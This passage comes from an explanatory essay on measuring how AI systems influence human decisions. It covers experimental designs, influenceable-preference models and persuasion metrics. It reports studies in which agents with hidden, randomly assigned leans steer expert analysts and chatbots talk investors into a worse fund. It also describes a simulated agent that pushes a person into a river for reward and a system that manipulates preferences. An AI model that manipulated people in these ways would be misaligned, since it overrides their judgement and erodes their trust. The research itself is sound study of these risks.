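Randomly assigning information and state separately, as in the two-by-two example, needs weaker assumptions because it estimates less. In *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018) propose a related design that gives some people information about the mediator and withholds it from others. This design identifies the total effect and the controlled direct effect without assuming that the researcher has recorded every relevant background trait, but it cannot identify indirect effects on its own.

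The two-by-two experiment requires more than random assignment. One manager's treatment must not affect another's answer, as it could if they discuss the contract. The added information must not change a manager's state, and changing the state must not add information. Managers must also respond to a state produced by the researcher as they would if it had arisen naturally, a condition that Imai and colleagues consider essential. For example, a manager who suspects that the deadline is part of an experiment may ignore it.

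If these conditions hold, the researcher learns the effects of the two interventions. To learn how much of an existing message's influence took each route, the researcher must also be able to separate the message's parts, which is often possible. Pearl points out that changing the manner or timing of an action can switch off a route. For example, sending the Friday text on a Tuesday morning roughly removes the effect of the original hour.

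### When a state carries information

The most serious objection to the model is that states and beliefs are not really separate. Fear of relying on a supplier with a single warehouse may be a sound response to a real danger. If four experienced colleagues have approved the contract, their agreement puts pressure on the manager, but it is also evidence that the contract is good. A state can also change beliefs. A tired manager may skip the clause on the exit fee and think the contract is easy to leave. So a measured state effect might include some good reasoning, and an experiment that holds beliefs fixed might miss some of the damage a state does by changing them.

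For the first problem, the researcher can give the information to everyone. All the managers learn that four colleagues have approved, but only half have to answer while those colleagues wait in the room. Any difference between the halves is then unlikely to come from the evidence. A critic could reply that a bare fact does not always convey what a feeling does, since someone can know about a risk without appreciating how serious it is. That is true, but an apt feeling should still respond to quality. If the fear helps managers see the danger, it should make them refuse risky contracts more often than safe ones. If it raises approval of both kinds equally, it is not helping them tell the two apart. (Whether an emotion comes from the decision itself or from something unrelated also matters.)

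The second problem requires deciding what counts as part of the state effect. If the hour makes managers misread the contract, the simplest policy is to include the resulting approvals, because the hour caused the misreading. The researcher can then measure the whole effect by randomly assigning the hour. A quiz about the exit fee would show that managers' beliefs had changed, but the researcher does not have to subtract the part of the effect due to that change.

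Removing the effect of tiredness on how a manager reads is much harder. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) describes a condition that Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005. In most settings, we cannot identify the effect along a chosen route if some variable on it leads to the outcome both by a path we want to count and by one we want to exclude. Tiredness would be such a variable if we wanted to count its effect on signing but not its effect on reading. The calculation would require the same manager to be tired and rested at once. A researcher could have managers read while tired and decide the next morning, but that measures the effects of two states at two times, and a night's delay may change the decision for other reasons.

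Some cases will remain disputed. For example, a supplier's real deadline is both a fact about the contract and a source of time pressure. Researchers should decide how to classify such cases before seeing the results, and publish the classification with them.

### When the influence changes what people want

So far, the standard for a good contract has stayed fixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes rational persuasion as influence that leads people to "authentically endorse their new beliefs". Endorsement is a poor test if the influence has also changed what they care about. For example, an assistant might spend a year teaching a manager to value convenience over cost, and the manager might then sincerely endorse expensive contracts. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that satisfying an induced preference differs from the flourishing that goes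 with an informed commitment the person can still revise.

In a standard Markov decision process, an agent moves through a series of states, and a fixed reward function scores its actions. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the problem by adding a variable, θ, for the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change θ, and θ determines how the person scores the next action.

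Carroll and colleagues' main example is an AI system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first, he scores each exposure at −100. The first exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure at +100. If the system maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at the time, the total is −100 after one exposure, zero after two, and positive from the third onwards. No single policy is best for both the original Bob and the believer, a situation Carroll and colleagues call *normatively ambiguous*.

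Carroll and colleagues show that whether influence seems desirable can depend on the story behind the numbers. In Bob's case, it seems obvious that the original Bob should have the final say. Someone who dreads exercise and comes to love it could have the same scores, but there the influence seems desirable. So the formal model cannot always show which version of a person should set the standard, even when we know every preference exactly.

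They compare eight standards and find a flaw in each:

| Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system profits by making people easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so any influence that wins the person over pays |
| The person's at the start | The system can lock people into old preferences |
| The one they would have had without the AI | The AI cannot help people improve on it, and harmful influence remains possible |
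| The person's at each moment, with any influence on it forbidden | Often only doing nothing qualifies |
| The person's at the next step alone | The system is less capable, and quick tricks such as clickbait still pay |
| A single "correct" set of preferences | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every one the person could come to have | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Serving a person's initial preferences can also produce strange results. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him to become a poet and remain one. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to the second standard, because raters judge an answer after it could already have influenced them.

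The last standard in the table is their own proposal, ParetoUD. A policy π must satisfy

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ the person could reach,

where EU_θ is the expected total score as judged by someone in cognitive state θ. Among the policies that pass, the system chooses one that no other passing policy beats for some θ without being worse for another. This would allow tutoring if both the beginner and the graduate approved of it. It would forbid showing Bob the conspiracies, but it would also forbid curing him if the believer objected.

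Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think ParetoUD would recommend inaction too often, and that influence on preferences is natural and unavoidable. They would limit influence rather than forbid it. They model beliefs and preferences as separate variables that can affect each other, and distinguish what the AI does from how it presents options. One limit, *reflective endorsement*, requires the person's dissatisfaction with what happened, judged by their final preferences, to stay below a threshold. By itself, this has the same weakness as letting the final evaluation decide, since the converted Bob has no regrets. Kanwal and Tran combine it with other limits, including one on conflict between a person's immediate wants and their deeper values. They describe their mathematics as a sketch, and a researcher would still have to choose the thresholds and find a way to measure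 the conflict.

For a single contract, the company's written criteria avoid most of this difficulty, because somebody chose them as the "correct" preferences and one message is unlikely to change them. For an assistant that people use every day, Carroll and colleagues measure influence the same way as harm, by comparison with how people would have changed without the system. That comparison could show that the assistant changed people's preferences, but not whether the change was for the better.

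### Training a system to ignore the state

Another approach avoids deciding which preferences are best. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. A person's preferences or political beliefs might qualify. Farquhar and colleagues train an agent on the effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate part. They score an action by the reward it would earn if the delicate part were as it would have been under some default action.

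In the contract example, the delicate part is the manager's state, and the assistant would earn

E[C(B_m, S₀)],

where B_m is the manager's beliefs after message m and S₀ is their state without it. An assistant that trains on plain approvals scores 60 for the state change alone and 55 for better information alone, so it learns to prefer pressure to an honest briefing. With the path-specific objective, the state change alone scores 40, the same as doing nothing, and the information still scores 55.

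In a small simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent's task is to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. A standard agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short path and earns 10. The path-specific agent takes the long way round and earns 1, but it uses the short path if the person ends up in the river by accident. It responds to the person's position but has no incentive to change it.

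The method needs a model of what would have happened under the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trustworthy policy, using a rule for how the delicate part normally develops, or freezing it at its current value. When effects unfold over several steps, experiments alone cannot identify the path-specific effect, so the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions.

Removing the incentive also does not remove the influence. With the path-specific objective, the assistant scores 55 whether it sends the information on a Tuesday morning or late on a Friday. It gains nothing from reaching the managers when they are tired, but it has no reason to avoid doing so. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar limit when they simulated a recommender system whose users grow more interested in whatever it shows them. Their method reduced the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful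 loss of accuracy, but some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some.

They conclude that the method is safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. Proving that a system is stable seems hard, although one bad example can show that it isn't.

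## Experiments that hold the quality of the outcome fixed

If an assistant wins more approvals for a better contract, the contract may deserve the credit. Researchers have three ways of ruling this out.

In an *equal-merit design*, a manager chooses between two suppliers that are equally good by the company's criteria, and a coin flip decides which one the assistant favours. If managers choose a supplier more often when the assistant favours it, the assistant caused the difference. This measures how much the assistant influences managers when following it doesn't lead to a worse choice.

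In a *dominance design*, one supplier is better in every respect that matters, and a coin flip again decides which supplier the assistant favours. A manager who fully understood both offers would have no reason to choose the worse one. If more managers choose the worse supplier when the assistant favours it than when the assistant favours the better one, the assistant has caused mistakes.

In a *same-option design*, all the managers receive the same contract and only the presentation varies, as in the Tuesday and Friday versions. This design can isolate the effect of one feature of the presentation, such as the hour, but it does not show whether the assistant could lead managers to a worse contract.

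### Fifty analysts and an agent with a random preference

People usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption with an equal-merit design in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026). Their participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what an action causes. The researchers belong to Anthropic or its fellowship programme, and the agent was Anthropic's Claude Code.

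The task concerned a fictional farming cooperative that runs an advisory programme for its members. Each participant spent about an hour with the agent estimating what the programme achieved, then recommended whether to expand it or end it. On the way they had to make four analytical decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

- whether to measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield per unit of operating cost
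- whether to compare farms by adjusting for their starting levels or by difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much each group changed
- whether to assess all member farms or only those enrolled in the programme
- whether to weight farms by how much they produce or count each one equally

For each participant, a separate coin flip set which option the agent would lean towards on each of these decisions and on the recommendation. Participants did not know about the leans, and KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that none of them suspected any. It also describes the agent's hidden instructions, which were to argue for its side honestly, falsify no data, and change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way.

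On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time.

### From 86% to a flip rate of 72 points

An analyst who ignored the agent completely would still match it about half the time, because the coin flip has nothing to do with the analyst's opinions. The 86% therefore overstates the agent's influence. The *flip rate* corrects for this. It is the difference in how often people choose an option, A, when the AI favours A and when it favours the alternative, B:

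F = P(A | AI favours A) − P(A | AI favours B).

There are only two options, so P(A | AI favours B) is the same as 1 − P(B | AI favours B). Substituting this gives

F = P(A | AI favours A) + P(B | AI favours B) − 1.

The two probabilities are the rates at which people follow the AI in each direction. If their average is f, then

F = 2f − 1 = 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72,

or 72 percentage points, which is the effect that Herdağdelen and colleagues report (p < 0.001).

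A general preference for one option cancels out. Suppose A is so popular that participants follow the agent towards A 100% of the time, but towards B only 72%. The average is still 86% and the flip rate still 72 points.

If nobody chooses an option just to defy the agent, the flip rate is the share of choices that the agent's lean decided, here 72%. In the other 28%, the participant would have chosen the same option whichever one the agent favoured. The agent happened to favour that option in half of those cases, so 72 + 14 = 86% of choices matched its lean. If some people do defy the agent, it decided more than 72% of choices in the direction it favoured, because the flip rate subtracts the defiers from the followers.

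KIberblick reports that when the agent disagreed with participants who had already taken a side, 60% of them switched. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate that the agent's lean changed the switching rate by 53 percentage points (p < 0.001), which implies that only about 7% switched when the agent agreed with them. This is perhaps the most striking result in the trial, because people who declare a position are probably surer of it than those who don't. However, it probably rests on a minority of the decisions, since the agent usually stated its preference before the participant had taken a position.

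### The effect on the final recommendation

The lean had a smaller effect on the recommendation itself, 17 points (p = 0.069). If the lean made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time, and researchers conventionally want less than 5%. These figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 35 points, so the effect could be zero or large. Herdağdelen and colleagues also estimated that the lean made participants 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but this result is even less certain (p = 0.110).

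The 17 points measure only the effect of the agent's final push, so they don't show that the analysts kept control of the recommendation. By then the agent had already influenced what the analysts measured and which farms they counted, and those decisions affected the estimate they saw. In an exploratory analysis, the four earlier leans alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. That result needs repeating with new participants, but it is plausible, because an assistant that has chosen how to count late deliveries may not need to argue for the contract.

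Afterwards, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Asking participants what had influenced them would therefore have missed most of the agent's influence. The omission need not be self-deception, since someone defending a statistical method normally gives the reasons for it without naming the colleague who suggested them.

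### How far the trial generalises

Registering an analysis plan normally stops researchers from picking whichever analysis gives the best result. According to KIberblick, Herdağdelen and colleagues registered theirs only after the first 17 participants had started, so early data could in principle have shaped it. This is unlikely to explain a 72-point effect. It would be a bigger worry for a result that was barely significant at the 5% level, but the 17-point effect narrowly missed that level and the researchers did not present it as significant.

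The researchers acknowledge other limits, according to KIberblick. They used one task with synthetic data, and their participants knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third had worked as analysts for two years or less. A manager who has bought packaging for a decade would probably have firmer views about suppliers than these analysts had about crop yields.

The researchers also told the agent to take a side, which ordinary coding agents are not told to do. This difference matters less than it seems, because the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs when it had no assigned lean. Outside the experiment, no random assignment spreads the agent's influence evenly over the options, so thousands of analysts who use the same agent may all be pushed in the same direction.

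Usage records give a different impression of who makes the decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) had a model read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each decision to the user or the agent. The model credited users with about 70% of the planning decisions, meaning decisions about what to do and which approach to take. The two findings are compatible, because a transcript can show that the user made a decision but not what they would have chosen if the agent had favoured the other answer.

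### Who decides that two options are equal?

Herdağdelen and colleagues call the options in each pair defensible, which is a weaker claim than calling them equal. An analyst can defend two methods and still have good grounds for preferring one. If difference-in-differences suited the cooperative's data better, some participants who followed the agent towards it were taking good advice. The coin flip would still make the flip rate a correct measure of the agent's influence, but the researchers could no longer say that the merits of the options had nothing to do with that influence.

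One way to support a claim that options are equally good is to show that competent people disagree about them, as they do in data analysis. *Same Data, Divergent Results* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) summarises a study by Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues in which more than 450 researchers reanalysed the data behind 100 published papers in the social and behavioural sciences. Of the reanalyses, 74% reached the same conclusion as the original paper, but only 34% found an effect of nearly the same size (within 0.05 standard deviations). This much disagreement shows that there is often no single obvious method, but it doesn't show that the chosen methods were equally good, since some analysts may have chosen poorly.

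A researcher could instead run a pilot and keep only pairs of options that split people about evenly, but an even split doesn't mean that the individuals are indifferent. Ponce (2026), in *A divided crowd doesn't mean most people change their answers*, examined the answers of 612 people who saw the same pair of phrases twice, a few questions apart. The researchers behind the survey had asked about many pairs, and Ponce used 18 that had divided the respondents. Most respondents had a view and kept it for at least a few minutes. Only 12.3% changed their answer the second time, whereas two different people would disagree about 46.5% of the time.

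Managers choosing between a cheap supplier and a fast one could also be split, with half firmly preferring low prices and half firmly preferring quick delivery. An assistant that changes their choices overrides real preferences, but the flip rate could be the same 72 points if the managers were indifferent and the assistant only broke a tie. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher would have to ask managers for their preference before the assistant says anything, though asking might make them stick to it.

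Two options can also be equal only because the question is vague. In *yield per hectare or yield per unit of cost*, neither answer is wrong until the cooperative says whether it is short of land or money, and then one measure is better. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) gives some idea of how much this matters. In its experiment, AI agents analysed the same medical numbers under different descriptions, which made the apparent cause of a disease either alcohol or something the model did not expect to be harmful. With the model GLM-5.2, the description changed the rate at which agents reached a given conclusion by 88 points.

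The researchers then narrowed the question by telling the agents to estimate the total causal effect, and the gap fell to 72 points. It fell to 54 when they also pointed out that two recorded variables, follow-up visits and medication use, came after the exposure. An analyst who wants the total effect should not adjust for variables that the exposure may have changed, so these instructions made one analysis better than the other. The subjects were language models, and people might respond differently. Still, whoever writes the brief largely determines how many answers are "equally good", and therefore how much an assistant can influence the choice between them. For example, a company that sets its criteria for suppliers in January has already removed some of the assistant's influence over which supplier it chooses.

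### A fund that is worse whatever happens

A dominance design avoids the dispute about equality because the researcher can prove that one option is better. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) uses this design with two imaginary index funds. Each investor received 100 units of play money in each of six periods and decided once how much to put into a fund every period. The rest went into a savings account without interest. The investor saw the exact fees only after making this decision, and then chose between the funds.

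Both funds tracked the same index. Fund A charged an order commission of 2 units on each purchase and a management fee of 9% at the end. Fund B charged 6 units and 3%. With a commission of β and a management fee of α, the final value is

R = (x − β)(1 − α)G,

where G depends only on how the index moves. Since G is the same for both funds, it drops out of the comparison:

| Investment per period | Fund A: (x − 2) × 0.91 | Fund B: (x − 6) × 0.97 | Better fund |
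|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 39.1 | 37.8 | A |
| 100 | 89.2 | 91.2 | B |

The funds pay the same at x = 66⅔. A pays more below that value and B pays more above it, however the index performs, so no one's taste for risk can make the worse fund a sensible choice. Each fund has one lower fee, so the better fund is not obvious at a glance, and an adviser can always say something true in favour of the worse one.

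Greubel and colleagues recruited 4,198 people online and kept 3,700 after excluding those who failed comprehension questions or dropped out. Of these, 2,300 were investors. Some received no advice, and others talked to a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini or to a human adviser. A random draw decided which fund the adviser would promote. The chatbot's instructions named the fund but suggested no arguments or tactics, and the investors did not know about these instructions. Investors earned more if their investment did better, and a human adviser earned £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted fund.

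In one version the investors learned that their bank had provided the chatbot and that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on their choice. They did not learn which choice would trigger it. The results were:

| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one | Flip rate (points) |
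|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no stated interest | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 |
| Chatbot from the bank | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 |
| Lay human adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 |
| Professional human adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 |

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The chatbot with no stated interest therefore raised the share choosing the better fund by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. If investors had been learning from the chatbot how to compare the fees, they should have rejected its case for the worse fund. Most did little to test that case, most commonly sending the chatbot only one message.

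Greubel and colleagues expected the bank's interest to make investors more sceptical, but found no significant difference. Their estimate is too imprecise to rule out that the bank label protected up to about 9 investors in 100 when the chatbot promoted the worse fund. The warning was also hard to act on. Investors who knew only that the bank might profit could not tell which way the advice was biased, so the sensible response would have been to check the calculations.

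Participants had little to gain by checking, however. With average growth in the index, choosing the wrong fund cost an investor about 4 pence on 45 units and about 6 pence on 100 units. Participants earned £4.46 on average. Real savers lose far more to high fees over thirty years and might take more care, though many choose expensive funds. The experiment shows that people will follow a chatbot into a mistake that costs them a few pence, but it doesn't show how many would do so with their pensions.

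Bad advice misled even the group of investors who usually chose well on their own. Among those who invested at least 67 units, for whom B was better, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only about 48% did when a chatbot promoted A. Among those who invested less, for whom A was better, only 28.1% chose correctly without advice. Greubel and colleagues suggest that many people simply pick the lower management fee, which happens to be right for large investments. If so, the chatbot's advice replaced a rule of thumb as often as it replaced an understanding of the fees.

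The comparison with human advisers is somewhat weaker evidence than the flip rates. The researchers randomized which fund was promoted within each group, but they ran the groups on different days, so the investors who talked to humans may have differed from those who talked to the chatbot. Adjusting for age, education, financial literacy and other traits changed the results little. The bank's chatbot raised the rate of good choices by 9.9 points more than lay advisers did when promoting the better fund, and lowered it by 13.6 points more when promoting the worse one. The professionals came closer to the chatbot, but there were only 200 of them, and the data do not show a clear difference between the two when promoting the worse fund.

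Humans and the chatbot used much the same arguments, mainly about fees, and the small differences did not explain why the chatbot was more effective. Greubel and colleagues then had GPT-5 mini score every conversation for persuasiveness. Adjusting for these scores reduced the chatbot's advantage from 12.2 points to 2.2, or to 6.3 with further measures of language included. But GPT-5 mini had also written the chatbot's side of the conversations, and it may rate its own style highly. A high score also would not show that a message persuaded people by giving them good reasons.

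### Persuaded, or going along

A high flip rate does not establish manipulation. If each manager hears an honest case for only one of two equally good suppliers, most will choose that supplier, because they have no comparable reasons to choose the other. Rational persuasion alone could then produce a flip rate of 72 points. The equal-merit design randomises which supplier the assistant prefers but does not show how that preference affects the manager's choice.

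Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge this in their summary, which says that participants let the agent settle most of the analysis, "whether they were persuaded or went along". Some of their evidence suggests that participants went along. KIberblick reports that in 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But people can weigh an argument without saying so. We would expect people to repeat the agent's points afterwards if they found them convincing, but also if they needed a justification and had one available.

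A critic could reasonably say that a one-sided case is already manipulative. The agent influenced participants by "making the case for only one option", in the researchers' words as quoted by KIberblick, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. A lawyer also argues one side, but the judge knows this and hears from the other lawyer, while these participants had every reason to think the assistant was impartial. The agent's concealed bias counts against it on the hidden-influence definition, but may not on a definition that requires faulty beliefs, since both options were defensible and everything the agent told participants could have been accurate.

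Varying the agent's behaviour would help settle the matter, which adding participants would not do. Some agents could state their preference without giving reasons. If the flip rate stayed close to 72 points, the reasons were contributing little. Others could make the best case for each option before stating a preference. If that cut the flip rate sharply, the original effect had depended on participants not hearing the other side's arguments.

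Dominance lets us infer a little more, because a person who understood all the relevant facts would not choose the worse fund. Something must have gone wrong for the investors whom the chatbot led to choose it. They may have believed a misleading argument, or they may have followed the recommendation without considering the argument at all. Following it could be reasonable. Greubel and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini picked the better fund in 99% of test cases when asked neutrally, so investors had a fairly good reason to trust a chatbot to do sums. The instruction to promote the worse fund exploited that trust.

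Same-option designs keep the option fixed and vary how people are led to it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score. They randomly labelled the score as coming from a human or an AI, and separately varied whether it was too harsh or too lenient. The experts could then revise the score. Because the work is the same under both labels, its quality cannot explain why experts correct scores with one label more than scores with the other.

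The Transmitter describes an older experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered asking prices. The agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, but the altered prices swayed them as much as they swayed undergraduates. Most of the agents denied being influenced, while the students admitted it. Even here the presentation may carry some information, because an asking price usually reflects what a seller or a colleague thinks a house is worth. If the agents did not know that the researchers had altered the price, it would be reasonable for them to move their estimates somewhat towards it.

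Researchers can combine the designs. Suppose an assistant recommends one of two equally good suppliers, chosen by coin flip, and a second coin flip decides whether the manager gets the identically worded message on Tuesday morning or Friday evening. On Tuesday, 65% of managers choose supplier A when the assistant recommends A and 35% when it recommends B, a flip rate of 30 points. On Friday the figures are 75% and 25%, a flip rate of 50 points. The extra 20 points are a state effect, because only the timing differs. With 100 managers in each of the four groups, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 2 to 38 points, so a useful estimate would need a much larger experiment than the trial with 50 analysts.

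The 30 points on Tuesday could still come from either the assistant's reasons or the managers' habit of agreeing with it. The extra 20 points on Friday do the company no harm as long as the suppliers are equally good. The researcher would have to make one supplier worse and count how many more managers choose it on Friday than on Tuesday to find out whether the late hour also weakens the managers' discernment, their ability to separate good offers from bad ones.

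## Measures of how much consent was moved, and in which way

Researchers can use the approval rates from an experiment with good and bad contracts to measure influence in several ways. Two measures can rank the same messages in opposite orders.

### The persuasion rate

The *persuasion rate* is the share of people who approve because of a message, out of those who would not have approved without it. If a message raises approval among managers from 40% to 55%, 40 in every 100 would have approved anyway. The message changed the decisions of 15 of the other 60, so the persuasion rate is 15/60, or 25%. Unlike the flip rate, it requires a control group that receives no message.

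DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, use this rate to compare studies of advertising, elections and fundraising. Their formula also allows for people whom the message never reached:

f = 100 × (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y₀).

Here y_T and y_C are the shares who approve in the treatment and control groups, e_T and e_C are the shares who received the message, and y₀ is the share who would approve without it. If everyone in the treatment group and no one in the control group received the message, e_T − e_C is 1.

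These corrections can be large. In a hypothetical example from DellaVigna and Gentzkow, a mailed reminder to vote raises turnout by 1 percentage point. If the reminder reached 10% of the treatment group, and 80% of people were going to vote anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%. For a 1998 election in New Haven, they put the rate at 1.0% for mailed cards and 15.6% for a visit to the voter's door.

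A high persuasion rate can also mean that few people were left to persuade. A message that doubles the odds of approval has a persuasion rate of about 9% if approval starts at 10%, but about 47% if it starts at 90%.

*Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* defines the causal persuasion rate as the chance that someone acts after receiving a message, given that they would not have acted without it. It finds that the usual formula often overstates this rate, which can happen, for example, when the people who receive the message are unusually sceptical. In a hypothetical case, half the managers open the assistant's message. Only 20% of them would have approved unprompted, compared with 60% of the rest, so approval without the message would be 40% overall. If the message persuades 30% of the openers who would have refused, approval rises by 24 points among openers and by 12 points overall. The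 formula divides the overall rise by the share who opened the message times the overall percentage who would have refused without it. This gives 12 / (0.5 × 60), or 40%, when the true rate is 30%.

The formula can also understate the rate. Of 100 managers, 60 would not have approved without the message. If the message wins over 20 of them but puts off 5 of the other 40, the net gain is 15 and the formula gives 15 out of 60, or 25%, although the message persuaded 20 out of 60, or 33%.

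The researcher needs separate approval rates for good and bad contracts to tell whether managers approved the right ones, because even an accurate persuasion rate doesn't show this.

### Discernment and leniency

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two kinds of thing apart from how readily they say yes. In its simplest model, a manager forms an impression of each contract and approves it if the impression is favourable enough. Good contracts make a better impression on average, but the impressions overlap, so some bad contracts pass and some good ones fail. *Discernment*, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. *Leniency* depends on where the manager sets the threshold for approval, written c. The formulas are

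d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where H is the share of good contracts that managers approve and F is the share of bad ones. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52 and 85% becomes 1.04. A negative c means a lenient threshold and a positive c means a strict one.

Suppose managers start by approving 70% of good contracts and 30% of bad ones. A researcher gives some of them better information and changes the state of others:

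| | Good contracts approved | Bad contracts approved | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Better information | 85% | 15% | 2.07 | 0 |
| Changed state | 85% | 49% | 1.06 | −0.51 |

Better information and the change of state each raise the approval rate for good contracts by 15 points, a persuasion rate of 50%, so an experiment with only good contracts would find no difference between them. But better information halves the approval rate for bad contracts, while the change of state raises it by 19 points. Only better information improves the managers' judgement. If half of all contracts are good, it raises the share of correct decisions from 70% to 85%, whereas the change of state lowers it to 68%. Total approvals would suggest the opposite, since they stay at 50% with better information and rise to 67% with the change of state.

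Subtracting the approval rate for bad contracts from the rate for good ones would be simpler, but it can make a lower threshold look like worse judgement. The difference is 40 points at baseline, 70 with better information and 36 with the change of state. That slight fall from baseline occurs even though, in the model, the managers judge as well as before and have only lowered their threshold. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* makes a similar objection to subtracting the average rating of false claims from that of true ones, as misinformation researchers often do. It recommends measures such as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one. For the managers, the equivalent figure would be about 77% at baseline and 93% with better information.

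Researchers also have to check that an apparent gain in discernment isn't just general suspicion. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) describes an experiment in which people rated 7 true and 13 false claims, with some people receiving a briefing on the strategies behind misinformation first. The planned analyses tested separately whether the full briefing widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims and whether knowing the strategies lowered belief in true claims. The main outcome was still a difference in average ratings, and the AUC was a secondary measure.

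To use these measures, someone has to establish which contracts are good. In this form, d′ and c also assume that impressions of good and bad contracts vary by the same amount. In a small test, managers might approve all ten good contracts, and z(100%) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of approvals and 1 to the number of contracts, which changes the rate here to 10.5/11, or 95%.

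It is also much easier to show that leniency changed than that discernment did not. If each approval rate in the example comes from 100 independent decisions, the 95% confidence interval for the change in c runs from −0.77 to −0.24, so the managers have clearly become more lenient. The interval for the change in d′ runs from −0.52 to 0.55, so their discernment could have halved. Narrowing that interval to ±0.1 would take about 2,800 decisions for each rate.

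### Persuasion towards true and false answers

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that allows this calculation. The researchers paid 888 people for correct answers in a quiz of ten two-choice questions, which covered trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, or a human who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

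Liu and colleagues report how often people answered correctly. To convert their averages into d′ and c, we can treat choosing the persuader's answer as approval:

| Persuader | Chose the right answer when the persuader argued for it | Chose the wrong answer when the persuader argued for it | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 29.8% | 1.06 | 0 |
| Human | 78.0% | 37.6% | 1.09 | −0.23 |
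| Claude | 82.4% | 44.9% | 1.06 | −0.40 |

(The first row shows how often people chose the right and wrong answers on their own.)

Claude made people more willing to accept whatever it argued for, but no better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The managers whose state changed showed almost the same pattern. Human persuaders had a similar but weaker effect. Because the persuaders argued for the wrong answer about half the time, talking to Claude didn't improve accuracy overall. People who talked to it answered about 69% of questions correctly, compared with 70% for those who worked alone.

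In the same data, whether Claude looks better at misleading people or at helping them depends on the measure. Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 points when it argued for the wrong answer and raised it by 12.2 points when it argued for the right one, so it looks better at misleading them. But its persuasion rate was higher towards the right answer (41%) than towards the wrong one (22%), because far more people started out with the right answer. On the z scale, the two shifts are equal.

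The d′ figures are based on averages over people and questions, and the change in d′ has a margin of roughly ±0.2, so a small gain or loss in discernment is possible. In a follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, the same calculation gives a similar shift in leniency (c of −0.39), but discernment fell from 1.37 to 1.18. People also seemed to learn during the quiz. With each question, they became about 1.6 percentage points less likely to follow Claude to a wrong answer, but not clearly less likely to follow it to a right one. They did not become warier of human persuaders.

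On harder questions, people may be unable to tell true claims from false ones to begin with. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had 123 students answer 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. Each student then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The last conversation was about a question the student had been unsure of, and the model always argued against the student's answer. It persuaded 76% of students when it argued for the correct answer and 82% when it argued for an incorrect one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

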